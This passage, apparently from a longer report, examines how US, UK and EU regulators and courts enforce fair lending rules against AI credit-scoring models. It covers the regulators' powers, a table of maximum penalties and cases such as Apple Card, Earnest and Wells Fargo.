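The first objection is right about fair lending, but Regulation B still requires specific reasons for a refusal. No inspector has clear instructions to check whether those reasons are true. The second objection is partly right. Morrison Foerster reports that boards and senior managers "may" set limits on AI risk and name accountable executives, which is weaker than saying that they are responsible. The same passage supports the third objection, since the OCC says elsewhere that banks need no separate limit on AI risk.

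The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* had raised a similar problem with the April guidance. It was unclear whether a bank could name the person, rather than the committee, accountable for each AI agent. The November framework suggests an answer but does not require one.

According to *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), Reuters reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were nevertheless asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, their vendors and their human oversight. Examiners could use the answers to find a model that nobody is monitoring, but they are less likely to find a closely monitored model that refuses too many people from one group.

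### Britain's regulators

The FCA can demand documents, make a lender pay for an independent expert's review, restrict its business, order compensation and impose fines. It can also fine or ban individual managers. It could use any of these powers if a lender breached the Consumer Duty by ignoring a gap in outcomes between groups of customers.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate a lender that it suspects of breaking the Equality Act. If it finds a breach, it can issue a notice saying so and require an action plan. It can also seek a court order or help an applicant to sue, but it cannot fine a lender for discrimination. The Information Commissioner can audit a lender's use of personal data, order changes and impose fines, including for failing to offer the required safeguards on automated decisions.

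None of the three appears to have taken public action against a lender over a discriminatory credit model. In the closest case, the Information Commissioner ordered the credit bureau Experian in 2020 to change how it used people's data for marketing. A tribunal overturned most of the order in 2023, and the Commissioner lost an appeal the next year.

This leaves much of the enforcement to applicants. The nurse in Leeds could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides individual complaints for free, or sue in the county court, normally within six months. If the court found the discrimination indirect and unintentional, it would have to consider other remedies, such as a declaration, before awarding damages, so she might win and receive little or no money. A declaration could still help other newcomers more than a payment to her would, because the lender would find it hard to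 keep the 30-point deduction afterwards.

### Who will enforce the AI Act

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the national financial supervisor is the market surveillance authority for regulated financial institutions, which means it checks high-risk systems after launch. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. The ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, does not have this role, but national authorities must tell it about findings relevant to its work.

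EU member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. Some have chosen financial supervisors. Ireland, for example, named its central bank, and Italy's 2025 AI law gives the task to the Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators. Finland's financial supervisor has had it since January 2026. The German government's bill proposed BaFin, the federal financial regulator. Depending on the country, a credit bureau or software vendor may fall under a different authority from the bank that uses its model.

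The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. This is straightforward for a bank that built its own model, but a vendor depends on its customers, since only they know who repaid. The vendor should therefore require lenders by contract to test the model by group and send it the results.

The provider must report a serious incident to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. For a credit model, this means a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, which could include unlawful discrimination. But a provider that believes it can justify a gap in outcomes between groups will not consider it an incident, so lenders will probably file few reports unless they have already lost a case.

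Authorities can demand the technical file, the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Article 82 also lets them act against a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still poses a risk to fundamental rights. This is the Act's most direct route to a fairer model, because an authority could use it against the invented lender even if the lender had complied fully. No authority has yet used it against a credit-scoring system.

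Anyone may complain to the authority that a company has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but it cannot award the applicant a loan or compensation.

### What a breach can cost

| Law or regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| ECOA, private claim | Actual losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 for one person. For a class, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower |
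| CFPB | $5,000 a day, $25,000 if the lender was reckless, and $1 million if it acted knowingly, all before adjustment for inflation |
| FCA | No limit |
| UK Information Commissioner | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | No power to fine for discrimination |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
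| GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act's limit is the lower of the two figures. A fintech lender with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000, and a bank with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. The list of offences that carry these fines includes breaches of the provider's duties and of the deployer's duties in Article 26, but not failure to write the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27, for which national law has to set the penalty.

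The EU's equality directives also leave penalties to the member states, so a lender may be fined more for a missing technical file than for discrimination the file would have revealed.

### What decided the cases so far

In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, whose scoring method gave points for traits such as sex and place of residence. The method itself was enough to prove the case, without approval rates or a statistical model. The tribunal could prohibit the practice but not award compensation, so the applicant would have had to go to court for that. In 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman separately ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness, after objecting to its use of an upper age limit.

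**Apple Card, 2021.** New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry after Hansson complained about his wife's credit limit. It examined records on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and interviewed people who had complained. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no unlawful discrimination. It traced the differences within the couples who had complained to individual credit records. Someone who uses a spouse's card as an authorised user may have a thinner record than the spouse, even if they share all their money.

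The department criticised Goldman Sachs's customer service and its explanations of decisions, both of which the bank had begun to improve, but did not fine it. The department's comparison could detect unequal treatment of people with the same file, but not whether the files themselves were unfair to women whose husbands held the accounts. It also acknowledged that credit scoring and the law needed modernising.

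In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, according to Bank Director's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*. The attorney general said Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at the applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up formal oversight of them.

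The college default rate is an example of a proxy that predicts repayment. An applicant's score falls because of what other students did, much as the Finnish man's score fell because of his neighbours. Earnest settled, so no judge decided whether the variable was accurate enough to justify its effect. States are still bringing such cases, and a risk adviser quoted by Bank Director expected most banks to continue monitoring and testing.

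In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why it had automatically refused credit card applications from several people with good credit records. The authority did not have to decide whether the model was fair, which makes this kind of case much easier to prove than discrimination.

Minority mortgage applicants alleged that Wells Fargo's automated underwriting and scoring had disadvantaged them. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to let them sue as a class of about 119,000 people, finding that their claims had too few questions in common. Those who still wanted to sue would each have to prove that the model, rather than something else in their file, caused the denial.
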